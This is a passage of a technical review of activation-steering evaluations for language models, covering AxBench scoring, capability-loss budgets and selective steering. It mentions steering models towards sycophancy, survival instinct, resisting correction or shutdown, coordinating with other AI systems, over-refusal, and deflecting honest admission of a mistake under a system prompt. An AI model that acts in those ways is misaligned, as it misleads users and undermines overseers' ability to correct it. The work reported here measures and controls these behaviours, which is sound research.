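### AxBench and its combined score

The three groups working with real answers (Xu, Xenos and Castillo, with their colleagues) all used AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025. Its concepts are short descriptions such as "words related to fishing activities and experiences". A steered model has to follow ten instructions unrelated to the concept while still working the concept into its answers. A judge model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Most of the concepts have little to do with safety or truthfulness, so the concept score is at best a stand-in for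 a trust score.

The judge's instructions keep the three ratings apart. For the concept rating, they tell the judge to disregard grammar and coherence, so a string of fishing words can earn a 2. The benchmark then combines the ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$ by their harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the ratings is zero.

There is a good case for using the harmonic mean. The fishing words would be rated 2 for the concept and 0 on the other two ratings, which gives a harmonic mean of 0 but an ordinary average of 0.67. An ordinary average would also place an incoherent answer rated 2, 2 and 0 above a mediocre but usable one rated 1, 1 and 1, by 1.33 to 1. Researchers also need a single number if they want to rank ten methods or have a program choose a strength.

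But the number doesn't show what a method gave up. An answer with ratings of 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency scores

$$\frac{3}{1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1} = 1.2.$$

An answer with 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency also scores 1.2. An operator who needs the concept in every answer would prefer the first answer, which expresses it strongly but partly neglects the question. One who mainly needs the question answered would prefer the second. A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

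The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half of a model's answers are full of the concept but unreadable, and the other half are fluent but don't mention it. Taking the harmonic mean of concept and fluency for each answer and then averaging gives 0. Averaging each rating over all answers first gives 1 for both, so their harmonic mean is 1. Castillo and colleagues use both orders in the same paper, the first to report quality and the second to choose which strength to attack.

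Judge models also rate fluency rather poorly. Castillo and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings of 150 answers. The judge gave a 2 to only 15 of the 88 answers that people had rated 2, and a 1 to 10 of the 15 that people had rated 0. It put nearly every answer in the middle of the scale, so small differences between methods' fluency scores mean little. The judge agreed with people more often about the concept, 60% of the time, which was slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

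Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers from four steering methods and the unsteered model. People and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order by harmonic mean, which supports using that score for rankings. The group's own method ranked first because its gain on the concept outweighed its losses on fluency and relevance. People rated its answers less fluent than the unsteered model's on a third of the instructions and less relevant on 41%.

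Scores from different papers are not comparable. Xu and colleagues report a harmonic mean of 1.06 for difference-of-means steering on Gemma-2-9B, while Xenos and colleagues report 0.48 for the same method and model. Steering strength can't explain most of the gap, because the unsteered model also scores about three times as high in Xu's paper (0.50 against 0.17). Xu's group used ten concepts and Xenos's group used fifty, and the judges may differ too.

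### Full sweeps on four models

Castillo and colleagues tested several models at twelve control strengths each and published every operating point. They applied difference-of-means steering, which they call DiffMean, to three open models with about three billion parameters each, and compared it with their own model, Mancelle-3B, which they trained from scratch with a separate input channel for concepts. During training, this channel carried hints about upcoming text, and the model learned to rely on them. Operators can set the channel's strength while the model runs, through a method called conditioning, but they can't add the channel to an existing model.

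The table gives the concept score followed by quality, which is the harmonic mean of relevance and fluency. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and each figure is an average over 100 concepts with ten answers per concept.

| Strength | DiffMean, Pythia-2.8B-SFT | DiffMean, Qwen2.5-3B | DiffMean, SmolLM3-3B | Conditioning, Mancelle-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 | 0.27 / 1.33 |
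| 0.2 | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.31 / 1.78 | 0.32 / 1.67 | 0.27 / 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 | 0.27 / 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.04 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.09 / 0.04 | 0.91 / 0.13 | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.57 / 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.23 |
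| 6 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.01 | 1.31 / 1.19 |

On Pythia, raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but cut quality from 1.01 to 0.25. Almost the whole usable range lies below 0.4, where the sweep includes only one non-zero setting, 0.2. The grid suits Qwen but is too coarse for Pythia, where a strength of 0.1 or 0.3 might give a much better balance.

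The concept score on Pythia keeps rising long after the text has become incoherent, as the simplified model predicts. On SmolLM3 it peaks at 0.92 and then falls below its starting value. Either the failure of later layers that Xu and colleagues describe or the punctuation problem that Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw could explain this fall, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

A single published point would be badly misleading here, and Castillo and colleagues' own paper contains two different ones for DiffMean on Pythia. A summary table picks the strength with the highest concept score, which is 6. There the concept score is 1.11, the best of the four ordinary methods tried on that model, and fluency is 0.03. For tests against attackers, the paper instead picks the strength with the best harmonic mean of concept and fluency, which is 0.2. At that setting DiffMean is a weak but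 usable control with a concept score of about 0.5. Both rules are reasonable, and they give opposite impressions of the method. (The summary table prints relevance and fluency next to the concept score, so attentive readers can see the problem.)

Conditioning has a far better trade-off. Between strengths of 3 and 6, the concept score rose from 0.37 to 1.31 while quality fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. But the sweep stops while the concept score is still climbing steeply, so it doesn't show whether quality eventually collapses, or at what strength.

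The curves also cross. DiffMean on Qwen at a strength of 1 has a concept score of 0.61 and a quality of 1.47, a higher quality than Mancelle-3B reaches at any strength, even with no steering. An operator who needs only a little of the concept would do better with Qwen. At a concept score of about 1, conditioning gives higher quality, at 1.23 against 0.92 or less. These differences partly reflect the models rather than the controls, since Qwen had far more training.

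Simple instructions did better than either method on these two measures. Prompting Qwen to include the concept gave a concept score of 1.19 and a quality score of 1.70, which dominates DiffMean on Qwen at every strength from 0.8 upwards. Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia to follow such instructions. It scored 1.61 for concept and 1.35 for quality, which dominates every point on the conditioning curve. They consider the comparison unfair to their model because the fine-tuned Pythia saw concepts in the same form in training and in the test.

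Their stronger reply is a third measure, resistance to attack. When an attacker could add artificial tokens optimised to remove the concept from the output, the fine-tuned Pythia kept 33% to 42% of its concept score, while conditioning kept 81% to 91%. Conditioning therefore stays on the frontier when resistance is included, although there is no reason to choose it on concept and quality alone. The attack tests used only one strength of each method, so how resistance changes along each curve is unknown.

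### Purer vectors, tuning and quality gates

If impurities in a steering vector reduce fluency without strengthening the concept, a purer vector should lose less fluency for the same amount of concept. Xenos and colleagues tested this by building vectors for ten AxBench concepts twice, once from texts with a natural mix of topics and once from texts of which about 90% concerned a single topic. The skewed data cut the harmonic mean of a simple averaged vector from 0.565 to 0.306. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, kept 88% of its score. It first removes directions along which other concepts vary as much as the target does.

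With ordinary data, the same method raised the harmonic mean on Gemma-2-9B from 0.48 for plain difference-of-means steering to 0.84. An instruction in the prompt still scored higher, at 1.03. Xu and colleagues instead trained a vector with a penalty for making good answers less likely, which raised the harmonic mean on the same model from 1.06 to 1.65 on their version of AxBench. Both methods change only the direction of the vector, so much of the loss from the standard recipe must be avoidable.

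These results depend on how the researchers chose the steering strength. For AxBench, Xenos and colleagues chose the best strength between 0 and 1 separately for each concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen strengths for plain difference-of-means steering (CAA) ranged from 0.1 to 1, with 16 of the 50 concepts at 0.1. For their own method, 41 of the 50 were between 0.5 and 0.8. An operator who used one strength for all concepts would therefore probably lose less with the new method than with CAA, but tuning per concept hides this advantage. The researchers also chose the strengths using the same answers they then scored. With only ten answers per concept, picking the best of about ten noisy results makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

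A steering strength that works for one answer may also fail over a longer conversation, which a frontier measured on single answers would not show. Xenos and colleagues tuned each method on the first turn and then continued for 20 turns, with 30 conversations per method. Under CAA, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck repeating itself. Under their own method, it fell from 98% to 83%. With prompting, it stayed at 100%, but the share of replies that mentioned the concept fell from 91% to 71%.

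For personality traits and emotions, the same researchers replaced the harmonic mean with a quality gate. They reported the strongest expression of a trait at any setting where fluency and adherence to the prompt both stayed above 85 out of 100. A gate is easier to interpret than a combined score because readers know the minimum quality of the text. It works much like the limits other researchers set on lost benchmark accuracy. But it shares the weakness that Ficiu and colleagues see in hand-picked limits, and a slightly stricter judge would exclude settings that people find readable. Xenos and colleagues report that their method keeps its lead at other cut-offs, and they published Pareto plots alongside the gated scores, which is the better safeguard.

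Gates can also make a method appear to improve when it hasn't. For example, a method's best scores on four concepts, among settings that pass the gate, might be 90, 80, 40 and 30, for an average of 60. Under a tighter gate, the first two scores fall to 85 and 75, and the other two concepts have no passing setting. If the researcher averages only the remaining concepts, the method appears to gain 20 points, rising to 80, although no concept's score improved. Giving each failed concept its unsteered score, or at least reporting how many concepts passed, would prevent this.

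## Steering behaviour within a limit on lost accuracy

An operator who mainly needs correct answers can set a quality gate on accuracy instead of fluency. The operator chooses a capability-loss budget, which is the largest acceptable drop in benchmark accuracy, and then picks the steering strength that changes behaviour most within it.

Steering without a limit on lost accuracy can reduce accuracy severely. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested feature steering, a related technique that turns individual features inside a model up or down. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 87% to 73% on one with 70 billion. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also propose choosing the steering strength under a budget, such as a cap on the rise in cross-entropy.

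*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied three limits on lost accuracy to contrastive activation addition (CAA), then tested every chosen setting on fresh questions.

### How Raj chose the settings

The study covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, which makes 56 cases. The behaviours are sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Many of the cases, such as making a model more sycophantic, are not controls that anyone would want.

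Each behavioural question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score is the probability the model assigns to that answer, divided by the total probability it assigns to both. Raj split the questions into three groups, for building the vectors, choosing the settings and running the final test. These groups had 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, but only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility.

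Raj first chose the layer, without considering accuracy at this step. Every layer was tested at strengths of −1 and 1, then a window of nine layers around the best one was tested at nine strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. The chosen layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through three of the models and between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

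With the layer fixed, Raj measured accuracy at each strength on about 1,400 to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at strength $\alpha$. A strength fits the budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon,$$

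where $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, meaning 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. From the strengths that fit, the rule takes the one with the largest effect on behaviour. If none of them helps, it leaves the model unsteered.

The rule applies each limit to the lower bound of the confidence interval, so a setting can fail even when its measured loss is within the limit. Suppose that steering changes 90 of 1,500 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy does not change, but the 95% interval for the change extends down to about −1.2 points, so the setting fails the 1-point limit. With the same amount of noise, the 3-point limit permits a measured loss of only about 1.8 points.

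Choosing the layer on behaviour alone could also have missed a neighbouring layer with a slightly weaker effect but a much smaller loss of accuracy. The resulting frontier therefore covers only the strengths available at one layer, and CAA might do better if other layers were considered. But the procedure used the accuracy data to choose between only a few strengths per case, which made it less likely to select one that scored well by chance.

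### Relative dose

Raj rescaled the seven behaviour vectors at each layer to the same length, so a strength of 1 means the same for refusal as for sycophancy at that layer. Since raw strengths still can't be compared across layers or models, Raj also reports a relative dose, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length $r$ of an unsteered activation:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}.$$

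If $v$ has length 2 and activations typically have length 10, adding $v$ at a strength of 1.5 gives a relative dose of 0.3. In a model whose activations typically have length 100, the same addition gives a relative dose of 0.03 and would probably do very little.

Real models differ by more than that. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used CAA with vectors of length 1 to lengthen or shorten the reasoning of four models. They recorded how far they could raise the strength before the models began to repeat themselves or fail to stop. The last column of the table divides this strength by the typical activation length.

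| Model | Typical activation length | Highest strength with few or no failures | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 200 | 0.50 |

A steering strength of 40 is safe for Qwen but ten times too high for Mistral. The usable strengths differ by a factor of 50, and the relative doses by a factor of less than six. Using relative dose therefore removes most of the difference in scale, but applying Llama's highest dose to Qwen would still ruin Qwen's output.

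Raj used relative dose only to describe the settings after choosing them. The sweep tested the same nine raw strengths on all four models, so it may well have covered a wider range of relative doses in some models than in others.

### Results on held-out questions

After choosing a setting, Raj tested it unchanged on held-out data. A setting passed on behaviour if the lower confidence bound on its effect was above zero. It passed on accuracy if it again stayed within the limit on lost accuracy on all three benchmarks, this time with new questions. When a setting failed, Raj didn't pick another, since that would have meant using the held-out questions for tuning.

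The behavioural effects carried over almost fully to held-out questions, but accuracy held up less well. Across the 109 distinct settings that the three budgets produced, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, so the settings with the largest gains on the selection questions generally had the largest gains on the held-out ones too.

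| Budget | Cases with any steering | Passed both held-out tests | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a 1-point limit on lost accuracy, the rule left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the 24 steered cases, 23 passed on behaviour but only nine on accuracy. With a 3-point limit, 48 of the 55 steered cases passed on behaviour and 44 on accuracy.

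Results for the 1-point budget alone would have made CAA look nearly useless, and results for the 5-point budget alone would have hidden how quickly it stops working under a tighter limit. The choice of budget also affects which model looks easiest to steer. Mistral passed in four of its five steered cases at 1 point, far above the overall rate, but at 3 points it had the worst record of the four, with eight of 14. Qwen2.5 had the best at 3 points, with 12 of 14. (Four out of five is a small sample, of course.)

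Pass rates don't show how much more behaviour changes under a looser limit on lost accuracy, which an operator would want to know before accepting a 5-point loss. To find this, readers need Raj's heat maps, which give the behavioural change and the worst lower bound at every steering strength.

Raj cautions that the poor results at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals as well as real losses. In the example above, a control failed even though it had no effect on average accuracy. The selection rule adds to the problem because it selects the strongest effect within the limit, which tends to favour settings close to that limit. A setting that only just meets the limit on one set of questions has roughly an even chance of missing it on another. Using four times as many questions would halve the width of the intervals and show how many of the failures are real.

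The 32 unsteered cases are those where strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 all failed, and the grid included no weaker strength. If the loss grows with the square of the strength, as it does in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov's group, a strength of 0.25 would keep about half the effect of 0.5 with a quarter of the loss. That setting might have been usable in some of the 32 cases.

### Controls with random and relabelled directions

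A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the direction of the vector matters, since any large disturbance might shift a model's choice between two answers. Raj therefore compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of substitute, using 20 directions of each kind:

- Random directions with the same length as the CAA vector.
- Label-shuffled directions, built from the same pairs of answers after swapping the two answers in about half of the pairs at random.
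- Random directions scaled until they disturbed the model's output about as much as CAA did on 48 prompts about other behaviours, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The scaled directions are included because a model may hardly react to a random vector of ordinary length. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, a vector built from randomly relabelled examples lowered fluency by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 2, while an ordinary difference-of-means vector lowered it by 0.26 at a slightly lower nominal strength. If a steering vector only beats a substitute that barely changes the output, its effect could still come from disruption. Matching the KL divergence comes closer to ruling that out.

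On average, all three kinds of substitute barely changed behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction is as likely to increase the behaviour as to decrease it, so the effects cancel out. A more informative measure is the number of settings at which CAA had a larger effect than nearly all of its 20 substitutes (above their 97.5th percentile).

| Model | Settings | Mean gain with CAA | CAA beats random | CAA beats label-shuffled | CAA beats KL-matched |
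|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23 | 0.168 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 0.088 | 29 | 17 | 27 |
| Mistral | 30 | 0.163 | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 24 | 0.081 | 24 | 19 | 20 |

CAA clearly has an effect that adding an arbitrary vector of the same size doesn't. The label-shuffled directions are the hardest to beat, particularly on Llama 3.1, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) offers a likely reason. On Qwen3-14B, it found that a quarter of 320 shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. About nine in ten of its random directions were within roughly 0.02 of zero. The result for shuffled directions is at odds with Raj's description of shuffling as destroying the vector's semantic alignment.

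If the two answers in every pair differed by exactly the same vector $d$, any shuffled average would be a multiple of $d$, and rescaling it to full length would produce $d$ or $-d$. Real pairs differ from one another, but they often share enough of a common direction that much of it remains after shuffling. In the test by Luo and colleagues, four shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8 with it. Some of Raj's shuffled controls are therefore probably imperfect copies of the CAA vector. This makes it impressive when CAA beats them, and a failure to beat them is only weak evidence against CAA.

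Raj treats these counts as descriptive because each comparison has only 20 substitutes. The counts measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether CAA reduces accuracy more than a random direction that disturbs the output equally.

### Skills outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks that were not used to choose them. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model works through in writing. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

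The GSM8K figure is alarming but rough. Raj used 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 cases individually show a statistically supported fall. If steering spoiled ten right answers and corrected four wrong ones, accuracy would drop by 9.4 points, but the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 2. The average over all cases is more reliable than any single result, but it comes from the same 64 questions and four unsteered models. It also includes the 15 steered cases that had already failed a held-out test, so some of the loss may come from settings that a careful operator would have rejected.

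Steering could plausibly lower GSM8K scores while MMLU scores stay steady, because it has more chances to do damage in a long answer. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy didn't change at any strength when they steered only the last token position, where the model picks its answer. When they steered every position, it fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K because steering can disturb each token of a written solution. The same effect may explain why MMLU scores didn't reflect the damage that CAA-H did to Mistral's open-ended answers. MMLU was somewhat sensitive to steering in Raj's study, where it was often the benchmark that limited the strength on Llama 3.1, but a multiple-choice test probably underestimates the damage to long answers.

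Steering doesn't always reduce accuracy by 10 points. Bhandari and Wade steered sentiment in three of the same model families, at strengths that gave between 30% and 50% of the largest effect they could get, and lost only 2 to 5 points on GSM8K. However, their procedure accepted only effect levels that reduced accuracy by less than 10 points, which partly explains the small losses.

An operator could add GSM8K to the protected tests, but other skills would remain unprotected. A limit on perplexity might cover more of them. In Raj's data, perplexity rose closely with relative dose (a rank correlation of 0.819, against 0.572 for losses on GSM8K), so a perplexity limit would act much like a cap on the dose and would be a less reliable guide to losses in mathematical ability.

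The budget also doesn't limit changes in behaviours that the operator didn't mean to change. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behaviour at a relative dose of 0.20 and measured the other six. Steering about 42% of the way through the models shifted those six by an average of 0.036, in either direction, compared with at most 0.016 at the other depths tested. Steering at the 42% point therefore seems especially likely to move other behaviours, and 15 of the 21 layers chosen for the two Llama models and Mistral are at that depth.

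The three benchmarks also do not measure over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, although refusal is one of the behaviours that Raj steered. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that general accuracy tests are a poor substitute for measuring it directly. When they ranked steering methods by how much each increased false refusals, the ranking correlated weakly or even negatively with the rankings on most other side effects.

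A method can be on the frontier for one set of tests and off it for another. Yang and colleagues checked how often this happens by drawing a million random sets of weights for eleven side effects. For each set, they looked for any steering setting that beat a prompted instruction on both the target concept and the weighted side effects. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible combinations, such a setting existed for less than 0.2% of the sets. When nearly all the weight was on a few side effects, it existed for 11% of the sets on the smaller of their two models and 8% on the larger. Their conclusion that prompting is hard to beat holds under most priorities, but an operator with one overriding concern could reasonably conclude the opposite.

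### From two options to free text

Raj measured the behaviours on two-option questions, and the effects carried over unevenly to written answers. Using the settings from the 3-point budget, the models answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
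|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering away from hallucination slightly increased hallucination, the opposite of the intended effects. The differences for hallucination are small, and Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, so they may be noise, in which case the steering would have had no measurable effect. On TruthfulQA, again with two options per question, the same hallucination vectors worked as intended in seven of eight cases.

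Stronger steering can produce hallucination in free text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, raised the hallucination score of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 60 points out of 100 compared with a prompt. They set no limit on lost accuracy, and they built their vectors from prompts written to bring out the trait, so either difference could explain the contrast with Raj's result. Across 50 behaviours, the target trait peaked at a low or moderate steering strength, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell sharply as the strength rose. Average relevance was 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting.

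In Raj's experiments, steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal left seven of 24 answers unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and steering it towards hallucination left five of 24 unfinished. Raj removed these prompts before judging, so the scores in the table exclude the answers that steering damaged most obviously.

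## Steering only some tokens or some requests

Most of the steering methods above steer every token of every answer equally strongly, even when the question is harmless and no steering is needed. A critic of frontier reporting could object that this uniform steering causes the losses. A control that acted only where an answer needed it would lose almost nothing, and its frontier would shrink to a single point with high trust and high utility. On this view, the trade-off is an artefact of early methods, and researchers should build better controls instead of measuring the failings of bad ones.

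Purer steering vectors already avoid much of the lost fluency. Developers can also narrow a control by steering for only part of the answer, or only when a detector finds that a request or a token needs it. But a narrower control has less effect overall, as does an ordinary control at lower strength. If a new control does less damage, it may have moved the frontier outwards, by reaching a combination of trust and utility that the old control couldn't reach at any setting, or it may just have moved to a milder point on the old frontier.

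Let $F(t)$ be the highest utility that the old control achieves at any setting $s$ with a trust score of at least $t$:

$$F(t) = \max\{\,U(s) : T(s) \ge t\,\}.$$

A new control with trust $T'$ and utility $U'$ moves the frontier outwards if $U' > F(T')$. Suppose an old control can reach (trust, utility) scores of (75, 88) and (90, 70), but its inventors published only the second pair. Another team then adds a detector and publishes (74, 87). The old control's milder setting beats the new control on both scores, but the published results make it look as if the detector recovered 17 points of utility.

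### Steering only the start of an answer

Brief steering is a promising way to produce refusals, because a model that has begun an answer with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse without further steering. Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Token Can Be Enough* with a method they call Prefix Steering, which adds the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt or, in some cases, at the next few tokens as well. Full steering continues to the end of the answer.

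The main comparison used OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and measured safety on HarmBench and capability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each steering duration, it used whichever of four strengths gave the most safety while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. Steering only a short prefix achieved most of the safety of full steering, and steering for longer added a little safety but lost more accuracy.

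This comparison varies duration and strength together, with one operating point per duration. The 80% rule is also loose, since a model that scores 50% without steering may fall to 40%, twice the loss that Raj's loosest budget allows. Full steering at a strength that uses up this allowance will look much worse than steering only a prefix and using little of it, even if slightly weaker full steering would have been nearly as safe and far more accurate.

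Zhu and Zhu therefore also plotted one-token, five-token and full steering at four strengths each. Steering only the first one or five tokens gave a better frontier, with similar safety and higher accuracy. This is the right kind of evidence that the frontier moved outward, but the strengths were very widely spaced, at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation. In Bhandari and Wade's tests on other models, the highest usable strengths were between 0.15 and 0.85 on the same scale, a range Zhu and Zhu did not test. Full steering might do much better at 0.3, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

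A stronger push at one token can partly replace a weaker push at many. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength $\beta^*$ at which steering only position $j$ roughly matches the effect, inside one attention head, of steering a whole set of positions $S$ at strength $\lambda$:

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that a later token pays to position $i$ before any steering. If the steered positions together receive 20% of the attention and position $j$ receives 2%, the single push must be ten times as strong. They note that matching full steering this way may also reproduce its damage to capability. If strength compensated perfectly for duration, shortening the prefix would only be another way of moving along the same frontier. The advantage of stopping early presumably comes from what this formula leaves out, namely that the model computes the rest of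 its answer without interference.

The pattern mostly held across four models and five tasks. In two of these tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and then state its final answer in a given format. Brief steering at the start still affected the format after the reasoning in between. In several cases, full steering or a strength that faded gradually gave more control than the short prefix. Neither HarmBench nor MMLU-Pro measures over-refusal, which a single push towards "Sorry" could well increase.

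### Steering a random share of tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token at random with probability $p$. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that full steering achieved. Steering towards fear or sadness needed about 70% of the tokens to keep over 75% of the effect. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering every token is largely unnecessary.

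But they held the strength at a value calibrated for full steering, so a lower $p$ also meant less steering in total. The natural rival is to steer every token more gently. Under the small-strength approximations, in which the gain is proportional to strength and the divergence to its square, steering a share $p$ of tokens at strength $\alpha$ gives

$$\text{gain} \propto p\alpha, \qquad \text{divergence} \propto p\alpha^2.$$

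Steering all tokens at strength $p\alpha$ gives the same gain as steering a random share $p$ of them at strength $\alpha$, but its divergence is proportional to $p^2\alpha^2$. For $p = 0.5$, that is half the divergence of random skipping. Under this approximation, random skipping is a less efficient way to turn a control down, so less damage at the same strength isn't enough to establish that the frontier has moved outward. Real models may behave differently, because the approximation ignores how each token influences the next. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, as we'd expect if the two settings partly substitute for each other.

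Steering only some tokens should help most when some tokens matter more than others and the control method can identify them. Prefix Steering selects tokens by position, while a detector can select them by content.

### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for honesty and another for compassion. In the honesty tests, a system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. The steering was meant to make the model admit the mistake despite that instruction.

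They trained a simple classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. The classifier supplies both a steering direction and a decision boundary $m$ along it. For each token, the control computes the position $\rho$ of the activation along that direction and leaves the token alone if $\rho \ge m$. Otherwise one of two selective methods changes it:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the activation to a fixed target well inside the honest range.
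- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it by $2\alpha(m-\rho)$, which at $\alpha = 1$ reflects it to the other side of the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target at 5. StTP moves a token at −0.1 by 5.1, while StMP with $\alpha = 1$ moves it by 0.2. StTP therefore gives a borderline token a large push that may be unnecessary.

The table compares both methods with uniform steering. A judge model scored honesty and compassion out of 100, and MMLU is accuracy in percent. Given a well-intentioned prompt, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

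| Control | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

StTP lost only four points of MMLU when steering compassion but 16 when steering honesty, more than uniform steering lost. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to where the honesty boundary lies. On this model, activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, fall near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so StTP steers text that is neither honest nor dishonest. The classifier was trained only on confessions and evasions, which did not determine where it would place exam questions. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP preserved capability under honesty steering.

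Among the three steering methods, a higher honesty score always comes with a lower MMLU score, and the same is true for compassion, so no method dominates another. Three settings of a single control would produce the same pattern, so these points alone don't show that selective steering moved the frontier. Herbster and colleagues did vary the strengths, and they found that StMP preserved capability across its whole range, while capability collapsed under uniform steering at high strengths. At low strengths, however, uniform steering might also reach a compassion score of 71 with little loss of capability. They published trait scores and MMLU scores by strength in separate charts, and plotting one against the other would show whether it does. For honesty, the chosen strengths of StTP and StMP were also the highest tested, so StMP's frontier may extend well beyond an honesty score of 62.

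The researchers chose settings that maximised the trait score within a limit on lost coherence. Coherence was judged on grammar and structure, not knowledge, so the limit didn't exclude the setting with the 16-point loss. This loss complicates a later result. The researchers had copies of the model play Among Us, a game where impostors lie to crewmates, and steered the impostors towards honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers attribute the rise to honesty because, they say, these methods don't measurably reduce capability. But StTP did reduce it at this honesty setting, so part of its larger effect may come from impostors playing worse.

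Steering only the generated tokens, and not the prompt, lowered honesty from 75 to 38 under uniform steering and from 77 to 42 under StTP. The instruction to deflect was in the prompt, and steering the prompt's tokens had probably weakened it before the answer began. The part of the text that a control can safely skip therefore depends on where the unwanted behaviour comes from.

### A gate for whole requests

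A detector can also turn steering on or off once per request. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that compares the activations at the end of the prompt with a refusal vector and averages the similarity over all layers. If the average is above zero, the method steers the answer first towards refusal and then gradually towards offering a safe alternative.

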